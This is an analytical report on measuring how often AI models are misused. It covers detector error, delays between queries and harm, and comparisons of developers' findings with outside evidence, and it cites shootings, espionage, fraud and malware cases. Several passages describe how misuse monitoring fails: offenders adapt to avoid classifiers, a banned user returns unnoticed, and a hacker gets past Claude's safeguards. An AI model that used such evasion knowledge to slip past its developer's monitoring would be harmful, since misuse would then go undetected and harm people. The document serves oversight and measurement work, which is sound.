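*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published by Visokay, Pan and colleagues in October 2026, estimates that in August 2026, 23.6 percent of web pages contained text that an AI model wrote or edited. Monitoring misuse is a similar problem, because it also involves estimating how common something hidden is with detectors that make mistakes. The estimate's 95 percent interval, from 22.9 to 24.4 percent, reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the detectors.

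The researchers randomly sampled about 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web that the Common Crawl archive took between January 2019 and August 2026. They deliberately included extra pages from the most heavily linked websites, which are rare, and then reweighted the results to match the archive. The result therefore applies to a defined population, pages that Common Crawl can reach and that have at least 500 characters of text. It doesn't cover pages behind logins or short posts on social media.

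To measure false alarms, the researchers ran their detectors on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI-written text on the web. They had set the main detector to flag 1 percent of human writing in standard test collections. On the old web pages, it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language, so a specificity figure from the test collections would have been badly wrong. They also ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which the main detector had flagged, so the main detector's flags were almost certainly mistakes.

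The researchers measured how much AI text the detector missed by testing it on collections of known origin, excluding any that its makers had used for training. Including those collections would have raised the main detector's apparent recall on fully AI-written English text from about 73 to 90 percent and lowered the estimated prevalence by roughly a fifth. An AI developer that measured recall on the cases it had used to train its classifier would likewise overestimate recall and underestimate the prevalence of misuse.

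Visokay and colleagues also repeated the analysis under 16 other sets of assumptions, most of which gave estimates between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. The estimate rose to 27.7 percent when they assumed that the detectors' accuracy had not changed since 2021, and fell to 5.2 percent when they assumed that the prevalence of AI text had not changed, but both versions fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, they let the detectors' specificity drift gradually, and the final estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. A rise in flags can come from more AI text or more false alarms, and the data could not fully separate the two. The narrow published interval therefore holds only if the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. The interval may also be somewhat too narrow because the model does not account for how similar pages from the same website are.

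AI developers could copy most of this method, but they have no equivalent of the old web pages, because there was never a period when people used their models and nobody misused them. They also need to measure specificity much more precisely, because an error of 0.05 percentage points would hardly affect an estimate of 23.6 percent but is enough to reduce the earlier misuse estimate from 0.083 percent to zero.

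### Where the formulas fail

Nobody knows d exactly. Coverage tables, recall tests and comparisons with a separate list of cases that outsiders have found can narrow it down, but they usually leave a wide range. Readers should then calculate the result for several plausible values of d, as in this invented example of a developer that found nothing.

| Assumption | Coverage | Recall | d | Upper limit on expected cases | Chance of a serious operation, from a 30 percent prior |
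|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 4 | 11 percent |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 10 | 23 percent |
| Unfavourable | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 100 | 29 percent |

If someone can rule out the unfavourable row, the absence of misuse reports from the developer is much stronger evidence that misuse is rare. If nobody can rule it out, publishing only the middle row would be misleading.

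Averaging the values of d does not solve the problem either. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.72 or 0.03. The average, 0.375, gives an upper limit of eight cases, but if d is 0.03, the developer could easily miss 50. Calculating the limit from both possibilities, rather than from their average, gives about 77 cases.

The formulas also assume that cases are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose that one operation sends 1,500 harmful requests through a single reseller, and the developer has a 20 percent chance of noticing the reseller. The developer then has an 80 percent chance of missing all 1,500 requests. At best, finding nothing therefore limits the number of separate operations to 15, not the number of requests, since each operation could involve any number of them.

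The results of repeated searches can also be correlated. If the developer has an independent 20 percent chance of catching an operation every three months, four quarters without a detection reduce a 30 percent prior to about 15 percent. But d might be 0.2 because the developer monitors only a fifth of the routes that such an operation could use, and catches everything on those. The first quarter without a detection then reduces the probability to 25.5 percent, and later ones don't reduce it further, because monitoring the same routes for longer doesn't reveal an operation on an unmonitored one.

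People who misuse models also adapt, so an estimate of d can go out of date. If a developer measured d at 0.5 in January and offenders then learned to avoid its classifier, d might be 0.05 by the summer. If the developer found no cases that summer and still used the January estimate, it would limit the expected total to six cases, when the correct limit is 60. Estimates of d should come from the same period as the count, and preferably from tests in which the testers also try to adapt.

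These limits all concern the number of cases, but one rare case may do more harm than all the others together. Suppose people use a model for 10,000 small frauds that cost victims $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Suppose also that there is a 2 percent chance that someone is using it to prepare an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage from the attack is $200 million, 20 times that of the frauds. The 2 percent comes from the earlier example, where it was the probability that remained after a search with a 95 percent chance of catching a serious operation found nothing. If the search had only a 20 percent chance of catching one (d = 0.2), the remaining probability would be 25.5 percent and the expected damage about $2.6 billion.

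A developer can therefore be right that misuse is rare even if most of the risk is still to come. Because d can be high on average but low for skilled and careful people, severe misuse needs a separate calculation, using d measured on the people most likely to attempt it.

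## Allowing for the delay between a query and the harm

Even a developer that detected every misuse query made last month could not yet say how much harm those queries will cause. Four delays separate the use of a model from a public report that it played a part in something harmful:

- the lag, from a query to the harm it contributes to
- from the harm to its discovery
- from the discovery to evidence that someone used an AI model
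- from that evidence to publication

Any of these delays can last minutes or years. Witnesses report a shooting at once, but a ministry may not notice for months that a spy is reading its email. Police can find the link to AI quickly when they have a suspect whose phone or accounts they can search. *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, who says that suspects expect their chats to stay private and so ask very direct questions. If there is no suspect, it is possible that nobody will ever check whether AI was used.

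Recent use looks safer than it will prove to be, because some of the harm it contributes to has not happened yet. Suppose that in every month of the past two years people made 100 queries that would each contribute to one harm, after a year on average. Suppose too that the lag is exponential, so a harm that has not yet happened has the same chance of happening in the next week however old the query is. By now, about 86 of the 100 queries from two years ago would have led to harm, compared with 63 from a year ago, 39 from six months ago and eight from last month. A chart of harm by month of query would show a steep fall, even though each month's queries will eventually lead to the same amount of harm. The effect is strongest for a newly released model, since all use of it is recent.

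### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that staff reviewed it and closed it for breaking the usage policy. They did not tell the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) and an earlier article in the same series report that some OpenAI employees had urged the company to alert the authorities, and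 that the conversations had included a mass shooting at a shopping mall.

Survivors and victims' families go further in their lawsuits, alleging that the reviewers found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that 30 complaints filed on September 2 also allege that the team in charge of OpenAI's public relations overruled the reviewers. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the original decision, and said public relations played no part. No court has ruled on these allegations.

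Soon after the ban, the teenager returned with a second account. Mother Jones reviewed material from her chat history and spoke to people with knowledge of the case. It reports that she used the account to discuss firearms and explosives and to create stories about mass killings. In August 2025 she asked for a scenario in which she attacked a college campus. In September she asked about testing a gun magazine, and a week later she uploaded a photograph of one she had 3D-printed. In her last exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings.

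OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who come back, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered the second account only after the killer's name became public. O'Leary said that it then shared the account with the police. OpenAI therefore had eight more months of evidence on its own servers that it had not connected with the person it had banned.

The public learned of these events in stages. The Wall Street Journal revealed the June ban 11 days after the attack. O'Leary disclosed the second account in a letter on February 26 and wrote that OpenAI would have referred the first account to the police under rules it had since adopted. In March the RCMP applied for an order to obtain the account data and stated that OpenAI was not under investigation, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). OpenAI's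 chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure to alert the police. The contents of the second account were not public until Mother Jones described them in September.

By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting, including one from the province, and asked the court to dismiss them. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, that it is not a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI also wanted to keep the full chat history sealed, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered its release with narrow redactions, mainly of advice on weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court is due to unseal the documents on December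 8, almost ten months after the attack.

Whether the attack would have happened without ChatGPT is a separate question. The period between June and February matters for the timing of evidence. Anyone who reviewed the ban at the end of January 2026 would have found that OpenAI had enforced its rules and that nobody had been hurt, so the ban would have looked successful and the decision not to call the police sensible.

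### Two attacks in Florida

The man accused of the attack that killed two people and injured six at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, had also used ChatGPT, writing more than 6,600 messages in the 12 months before the attack, according to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), which examined his chat history. He has pleaded not guilty.

The lag in this case depends on which query it is measured from. A year before the attack, the student asked whether the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing could have been justified. A month before, he asked about crashing a vehicle into a petrol station. On the morning of the attack, he asked ChatGPT 19 questions about firearms and mass shootings, the last about three minutes before the first shots. A company that flagged the earliest question would have had a year to act but only weak evidence, while a flag on the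 last few would almost certainly have been right but too late to use.

OpenAI says it identified the student's account after learning of the attack in late April 2025, and then gave the information to the police. It hasn't said whether its systems had flagged the account before. The state attorney's office later gave more than 13,000 messages to the Florida Phoenix, which published *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) almost exactly a year after the shooting. OpenAI had already made its decision about the Tumbler Ridge account by then, less than two months after it learned of the Florida case.

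All four delays were short in the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. Prosecutors say one victim's roommate asked ChatGPT on April 13, 2026, what would happen if someone put a human body in a dumpster. The students disappeared three days later, and searchers found the first body on April 24. Prosecutors described the chats in court records filed the next day, according to AP's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2* (2026). The roommate faces two murder charges. Some of his alleged queries came after the students disappeared, including one on April 23 about what "missing endangered adult" means, so a disturbing query can also be a sign of harm that has already happened.

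Murder cases like these make the delays look shorter than they usually are. Police investigate killings intensively and often have a suspect within days, and consumer chat histories can go back for years. Police put far less effort into most fraud cases.

### Theft in hours, fraud in weeks, weapons in years

Anthropic describes several groups of hackers that it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. With Claude's help, the hackers who breached one business software company went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another breach, hackers used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A third operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

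The victims of such thefts usually learn about them quickly, because the thieves want money. After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, the hackers put it on a public website to increase the pressure to pay. But the data included millions of payment card records, and the cardholders may not lose anything until a buyer uses their details much later. The delay between the query and the harm was hours if harm means only the theft, but it could be months if harm includes fraud against the cardholders. Few of them will ever learn which break-in was responsible.

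In the dating-app network that Anthropic found in April 2026, the harm built up gradually. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or up to 94 per user on average. Users had a message quota and bought coins to get more. Each purchase was small, and the software kept track of which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Someone who gave up on the app may still not know that the person on the other end didn't exist. Complaints to the police or a bank would therefore be a slow and incomplete measure of what this fraud cost.

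Hacking doesn't always cause harm within hours either. A Chinese-speaking group had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security software and network devices. One part of this work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group saved working attacks in a private collection. It can use them years from now without querying Claude again.

The delay is longest for weapons projects. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired a rocket, and the test apparently failed, since its members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell has a working weapon, but found that it had already built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude. If those tools contribute to an attack, the relevant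 queries will date from before Anthropic banned the accounts.

Anthropic judged that the bird flu project was in its very early phases, and it does not regard its biological cases as evidence of an imminent threat. One would expect a year without an outbreak whether these projects are harmless or one of them is dangerous but needs five years. Discovery could also be slow, because chikungunya, for example, spreads naturally and investigators would find it hard to distinguish a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.

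| Case | Query to harm | Harm to discovery | Discovery to AI link | Link to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Eight months from the ban; less than a day from the last query | None | At most 11 days for the first account | Days for the ban; seven months for the second account's contents |
| Florida State University | A year from early questions about political violence; three minutes from the last query | None | Probably weeks | About a year for the chat logs |
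| University of South Florida | Three days to the disappearance | Eight days to the first body | At most a day | None, since prosecutors disclosed it in court |
| ShinyHunters | Hours from first access to theft | Short when the thieves demand payment | None, since Anthropic saw the use itself | Up to about nine months |
| Dating apps | Minutes to weeks | Unknown, and some victims may never find out | None, for the same reason | About five months |
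| Chikungunya and bird flu research | No known harm; probably years if there is any | Possibly very long | None, for the same reason | About four months |

In the last three rows, Anthropic saw the use of AI first and learned about the harm afterwards, if at all. That removes one delay, but publication still took months. For much of 2026, a reader could easily have concluded that there was little misuse because Anthropic's September report had not come out yet.

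Outsiders may also discover the harm well before they learn that AI was involved. In July 2026, Microsoft described a hacking method that infected hotel guests' devices through the wireless network. Readers first learned from Anthropic in September that a Russian espionage group had used Claude in operations of this kind.

### Estimating how much harm is still to come

A simple model shows how far the lag can distort the picture. Let misuse grow at a constant rate g, and let the lag be exponential with rate k, so that the mean lag is 1/k. Among all the misuse queries made so far, those that are a years old have a weight of g·e^(−ga), because older queries come from a time when fewer people used the model. A query of that age has already led to its harm with probability 1 − e^(−ka). Multiplying the two and adding up over all ages gives the share of eventual harm that has already happened:

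share realised = ∫₀^∞ g·e^(−ga) · (1 − e^(−ka)) da = k ÷ (k + g)

"Eventual harm" means only the harm from queries people have already made. With a mean lag of one year, k is 1. If use doubles every six months, g is ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39, and the share is 1 ÷ 2.39, or about 42 percent. For every 42 harms so far, another 58 will follow even if everyone stops misusing the model today.

| Mean lag | Use doubles every six months | Use doubles every year |
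|---|---|---|
| One month | 90 percent | 95 percent |
| One year | 42 percent | 59 percent |
| Five years | 13 percent | 22 percent |

The correction for delay is small enough to ignore for data theft and most fraud, but it changes the conclusion for slow projects. A single figure for all kinds of misuse would hide this difference.

The formula assumes that the model has been in use for a long time. If a model came out six months ago and use has been steady since, a mean lag of one year gives a share of only 21 percent. The exponential lag is also fairly optimistic, because it allows many harms to follow soon after the query. If every harm took exactly a year, the share for a model in long use would be 25 percent instead of 42. No other pattern with a mean of one year gives a lower figure, so 25 percent is the worst case for such a model when only the mean is known.

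The mean lag is hard to estimate. Cases with long lags are missing from the record because they haven't happened yet, so the known cases are disproportionately fast ones. In the example with a true mean of one year, the harms that have happened so far would have an average lag of only about five months. An analyst who mistook that average for the true mean would conclude that 63 percent of the harm had already happened. The dated attacks in the table have the same bias, so their average is not a reliable estimate of k.

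Harm that has happened may also still be unknown. If the four delays are independent and exponential, each one contributes its own factor of k ÷ (k + g). Take a lag of one year, one month to discovery, three months to the AI link and four months to publication, with use doubling every six months:

share published = 0.42 × 0.90 × 0.74 × 0.68 ≈ 0.19

Out of 100 eventual harms, 42 have happened, but the public knows about only 19. Even the figure of 19 assumes that every harm eventually comes to light, which deleting records can prevent. If a provider keeps content for 30 days and the mean lag is a year, only about 8 percent of harms happen while the query is still on file. The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State histories survived because they belonged to consumer accounts.

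The delay also raises the upper bound for a developer that knows of no harm. If the developer would learn of half of all harms once they had happened, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 on the expected number so far. To include harm still to come from past queries, we also divide by the share of harm that has already happened, 0.42, which raises the upper bound to 3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.42), or about 14.

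### Alarming queries that never lead to harm

Not every alarming query leads to harm, even later. People write crime novels, research past attacks, boast and describe fantasies that they will never act on. Tsui and Riess (2026), in *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*, report that prosecutors in Massachusetts accuse a teenager of killing his mother and brother after using ChatGPT for "fantasy stories" about killing his family. He has pleaded not guilty. An unknown number of other people have asked for similar stories and hurt nobody. Journalists and courts examine the chat histories of people accused of violence, but almost never those of other people. Such cases therefore show how some attackers used ChatGPT, but not what share of the people who make these requests become attackers.

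There is little public data on that share. OpenAI has published a description of its reviews and a count of its police referrals, but neither shows how many of the users it banned for violence later hurt someone. Mother Jones, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a group of OpenAI leaders examined about ten cases in the summer of 2025. If the Tumbler Ridge account was one of them, at least about one in ten led to killings. But these would have been among the company's most worrying cases, so the proportion among all flagged users must be far lower.

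Anthropic's report has slightly more evidence on hacking. The Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly 50 organisations, and the report describes three that the group broke into or stole data from. That is a success rate of at least 6 percent per target, for a capable group that was trying hard. We can infer little from it about people who ask one suspicious question about a network and then lose interest.

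The number of messages is an even poorer guide to harm. The Tumbler Ridge shooter carried out one attack, but OpenAI's lawyers count more than 10,000 messages from her, none of which mentioned the school, and the province and the school district put the total at more than 29,000. In its defence, OpenAI also told the court that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. A risk score based on message volume would therefore have dropped by nine-tenths in the months before the killings.

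The topic of a flag may not match the eventual harm. In a lawsuit described by Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a woman's lawyers allege that OpenAI's software flagged her former partner's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. A reviewer allegedly decided the next day that this was a mistake and restored the account. But the harm alleged in the complaint is that the man used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about the woman and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. It would be wrong to count the flag as either a prevented mass-casualty attack or a false alarm.

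The correction for the lag therefore applies only to harms, not to queries. If 10,000 users make alarming requests and one in 1,000 of them will eventually hurt someone, the true total is ten. If 42 percent of that harm has happened so far, an analyst who counts it will find about four cases and underestimate the total by a factor of 2.4, whereas counting all 10,000 users would overestimate it by a factor of 1,000.

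A developer could measure the proportion directly by checking how many of the people it banned for violence in a given month, including those it did not refer to the police, had appeared in police or court records after six, 12 and 24 months. The result would need careful interpretation, because a ban or a visit from the police may have prevented an attack. The developer would also have to keep details that identify many people who will never harm anyone.

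## Comparing developers' findings with outside evidence

Police and court records are among the sources of evidence that an AI developer doesn't control. The people who collect this evidence usually start with a crime, a victim or a piece of malicious software, and work back towards the offender's tools. They can therefore find misuse that a developer's monitoring missed, or that never passed through a monitored service. But they often can't tell whether the offender used AI.

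### What outsiders can find and what they miss

After a break-in, forensic investigators examine system logs and the malicious software the attackers left behind. They can see what happened to the victim, whichever company's model the attackers used. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists some signs of AI use they can look for, such as software that sends requests to a language model while it runs, or an attack that moves faster than a person could. Attackers can remove or fake these signs. Many incidents are never investigated closely enough to find them, and most attacks never become public.

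Investigators sometimes gain access to an attacker's server because the attacker left it open to the internet or police seized it. The server may hold the attacker's prompts, plans, code and stolen data, including work done with several companies' models, so investigators can reconstruct an operation that each developer saw only in part. Careful attackers rarely leave a server open, so this evidence comes mostly from careless ones.

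Criminal forums show which tools offenders want and why. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that criminals of all skill levels were trying to run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid bans, but complained of poor results. One seller of hacking tools concluded that local models were "more of a burden than something productive". These complaints, which a developer could not have found in its own logs, suggest that the shift to open-weight models was still limited in early 2026. However, most of the evidence comes from unsophisticated users, because more capable attackers post much less in open forums.

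Victims can report losses from crimes that no company noticed, but they seldom know what software the offender used. *How Durable is Our Visibility* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 percent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Crime statistics combine many reports, so they can reveal a change too gradual to notice in individual cases, but they rarely record whether AI was involved.

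Court records can link a query to a harm more closely than other sources can, because prosecutors can obtain phones and account data, as they did in the Florida killings. But a case usually gets that far only if the police have a suspect they can arrest, so court records are a poor source on foreign espionage or fraud run from abroad. Charges also remain allegations until a court has ruled.

### A Russian espionage operation seen from both sides

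In 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft investigated the same Russian hackers, Anthropic through their use of Claude and Microsoft through the networks and devices they attacked. The hackers took control of hotels' guest Wi-Fi networks and redirected guests to pages with fake software updates. Anyone who installed one gave the hackers access to their files, passwords, microphone and camera. Microsoft (2026) described this campaign on July 31, and Anthropic described the hackers' wider operation in September.

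| Question | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How did the hackers get into the hotel networks? | Still under investigation, but similar equipment at many sites suggested a shared service | With stolen administrator credentials, at three or more companies that run guest wi-fi |
| Whom did they attack? | People using wi-fi at hotels and other venues in several countries | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including drone makers |
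| What did the malicious software do? | A detailed account of each program | Program names and main functions |
| What did the hackers use AI for? | A "significant portion" of their operations | Every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data |
| Who were they? | Part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments link to Russian foreign intelligence | An actor whose methods fit public reports of the same link |

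Each company could answer questions that the other could not. Microsoft could tell from the code only that someone might have used AI to write one program, which had a consistent style and unusually full comments. Anthropic could see the group's AI agents rewriting programs that security products had detected. It also knew about thefts outside the hotel campaign, including the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. But Microsoft could see how widely the hackers had compromised the hotel networks, which their conversations with Claude might not have shown.

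The two accounts are not independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so some of what it knew about the hackers' use of AI may have come from the developers. Anthropic pointed to public reporting when it attributed the operation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Neither account makes clear who noticed the hackers first, so the case can't show how much misuse Anthropic's monitoring misses.

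Readers also need to check what the number of targets includes. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. But Anthropic's count included organisations that the hackers had only scouted or planned to attack. Anthropic reported that one of the hackers' tools had stolen email records from at least eight organisations.

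### Two cases that outsiders found first

Outsiders sometimes discover AI misuse only because the offender makes a mistake. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes advanced malware of the same name that targets Linux and cloud systems. The researchers first thought a large, well-funded team had built it. Then they found source code and planning documents in a directory the developer had left open on a server. The documents described three teams and as much as 30 weeks of work, but files from TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI programming assistant, indicated that one person had probably directed the assistant to write almost everything. Within about a week, the software was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

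Without the open directory, the researchers would probably have kept believing that the three teams existed. They ask how many other advanced programs people have built with AI without leaving such traces, but one lucky find isn't enough to answer that. In their later digest, Check Point Research advise defenders to assume by default that AI helped to write malicious software. This is sensible for defenders, but an analyst who counted cases that way would classify nearly all new malicious software as AI misuse. VoidLink is evidence of what one skilled person could build, and the researchers report no victims.

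A second case did involve victims. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found publicly available evidence, including long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. According to Gambit, the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, then stopped the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring had not stopped the hacker, even though Claude had at first warned the hacker about malicious intent and later refused some requests.

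Other parts of Gambit's account are in dispute. Gambit said the hacker also turned to ChatGPT for advice, including on moving through networks, but OpenAI said its tools refused to help. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit also published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had commercial reasons to want attention, just as AI developers do. The best support for its account is that Anthropic, which had the logs, confirmed that the hacker got past Claude's safeguards.

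### Estimating the total from two lists

If a developer and outsiders each list cases of misuse, researchers can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark and release the fish from a first catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer knows of 60 cases in which people used its models for fraud last year. Outsiders know of 40, and 12 cases are on both lists. The developer therefore found 12 of the 40 outside cases, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all cases, there were 200:

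estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

cases on at least one list = 60 + 40 − 12 = 88

cases on neither list = 200 − 88 = 112

Chance can change the estimate a great deal because the overlap is only 12. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the 95 percent interval for the total is roughly 130 to 330.

Careless people are easier for everyone to catch, which makes this estimate too low, just as it made the earlier estimate of recall too high. Suppose there are 200 careless fraudsters, and the developer catches 30 percent of them while outsiders independently catch 20 percent. The lists then contain 60 and 40 cases, with 12 in common, as before. Now add 300 careful fraudsters whom nobody catches. The lists and the estimate of 200 stay the same, but the true total is 500, and the number of unseen cases is 412 instead of 112.

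The estimate is also too low if the developer and the outsiders share information. Suppose that eight of the 12 cases on both lists are on the outside list only because the developer told the outsiders about them. Without those eight, the outsiders have 32 cases, four of which the developer also found, and the estimate rises to 60 × 32 ÷ 4 = 480. An analyst who included the Russian espionage case in such a calculation would have to find out who had told whom about it.

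Failing to match cases has the opposite effect. Anthropic calls the Russian group GTG-20006, while Microsoft calls the hackers behind the hotel campaign Storm-2945. An analyst who didn't connect the two names would count them as separate operations. If this happened with four of the 12 shared cases in the example, the overlap would fall to eight and the estimate would rise to 300.

The two lists must also count the same thing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes an investigation in which the bureau connected more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims with a single scam network. Someone would have to group those victims by operation before comparing them with a list of operations.

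If a developer has found no cases, the formula gives no estimate, but an outside list can still indicate how well the developer detects misuse. Suppose outsiders have documented 40 cases on the developer's monitored services, and the developer had found none of them. By the rule of three, its chance of finding a case like these is probably no higher than 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 percent. If the outsiders have found nothing either, there is no basis for estimating how many cases both have missed.

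### How much difference the AI made

Even when investigators know that an offender used AI, they may find it hard to tell how much of the harm was due to it. People make many decisions between a model's answer and the harm, such as whom to attack and what to do with stolen data. In the Mexican case, Gambit didn't know what the hacker had done with the government employees' identities, if anything. An offender might also have done much the same without AI.

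Anthropic assesses uplift in hacking by speed, scale and depth. It doesn't set out a formula for any of these, but its cases illustrate what they mean:

- Speed is how quickly an actor gets through the work. The Russian group's agents, for example, could rewrite a detected program without waiting for a programmer.
- Scale is how much an actor can do at once. A single French-speaking activist pursued 42 political parties, media organisations and other targets, and got inside at least 14 of them.
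- Depth is how far an actor can exploit each target. The Russian group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days analysing it. They recovered a list of its components, the suppliers it depended on and details of an unannounced product.

To measure uplift, investigators need to know what the actor would have achieved without AI. For example, Check Point Research writes that one person built the VoidLink software in under a week, and that it would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. That estimate comes from a plan that an AI model wrote. Nobody timed a human team on the same task, so the apparent thirtyfold increase in speed isn't a measurement.

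An actor's record from before it used AI can help show how much the AI added. Microsoft has seen Midnight Blizzard use a similar phishing technique since August 2024, and does not consider it fundamentally new. Russian intelligence would therefore probably have stolen some of the same emails without Claude. If it would have reached five (an invented figure) of the eight organisations anyway, Claude's uplift is the theft from the other three. A lone activist has no team, so AI may account for a larger share of what that person achieved. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, but it is based on expert judgement rather than a comparison.

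High speed, scale and depth don't necessarily mean great harm. A hacker can break into 1,000 computers that contain nothing of value. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it found.

### What crime statistics can show

If AI were greatly increasing crime, the effect might appear in national statistics. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, considered this argument for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing complaints in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to Freenom closing its free web address programme. The numbers then remained stable.

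Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, since criminals also need web addresses and other infrastructure. They also mentioned an older theory that scammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better writing would not help. But they acknowledged that criminals might be adopting AI gradually.

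This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2025, but part of it is now outdated. The Russian group that Anthropic described used AI to choose and register web addresses, set up servers, send the emails and monitor the results. AI can now do much of the work that Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought was limiting phishing.

The FBI has since published two more years of data. It counts phishing in the same category as "spoofing", in which criminals disguise who a message is from.

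| Phishing and spoofing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Complaints from people aged 60 or over | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |
| Reported losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Average loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |

The FBI's complaint data are not a safe basis for judging how AI has affected phishing. They could support the conclusion that AI had made no difference, if one looked only at the number of complaints, or that it had made phishing more than ten times as profitable, if one looked only at the losses. Complaints from people aged 60 or over rose almost seventeenfold in two years, while all other complaints fell by more than half. A change in who complains, or in how the FBI records and classifies complaints, seems a more likely cause of this shift than criminals' behavior alone, and it could have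 affected the losses too.

The result of the comparison also depends on which crime is chosen. Between 2024 and 2025, phishing complaints fell by 1 percent, but complaints about investment fraud rose by 52 percent and those about criminals impersonating government officials by 87 percent. AI can help criminals commit all three, but so can many other things, such as the spread of cryptocurrency.

In 2025 the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, about 2 percent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses. Only 803 phishing complaints mentioned AI, but criminals may have used it in more, because a victim may notice something odd about a cloned voice or a fake video of a celebrity but has little chance of recognising that a model wrote an ordinary email. Some victims may also wrongly suspect AI. Because the complaints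 cover voices and videos as well as text, their total can't be compared directly with the misuse that the developer of one chatbot has observed.

The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. It points out that investment scams with a reported connection to AI cost $632 million, while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion. The FBI may well be right, but the gap between these figures doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

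Correcting for unreported crime doesn't solve this problem. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by the same factor. If so, the $6.3 billion accounts for victims who never reported the crime, but not for those who reported it without knowing that the criminal had used AI.

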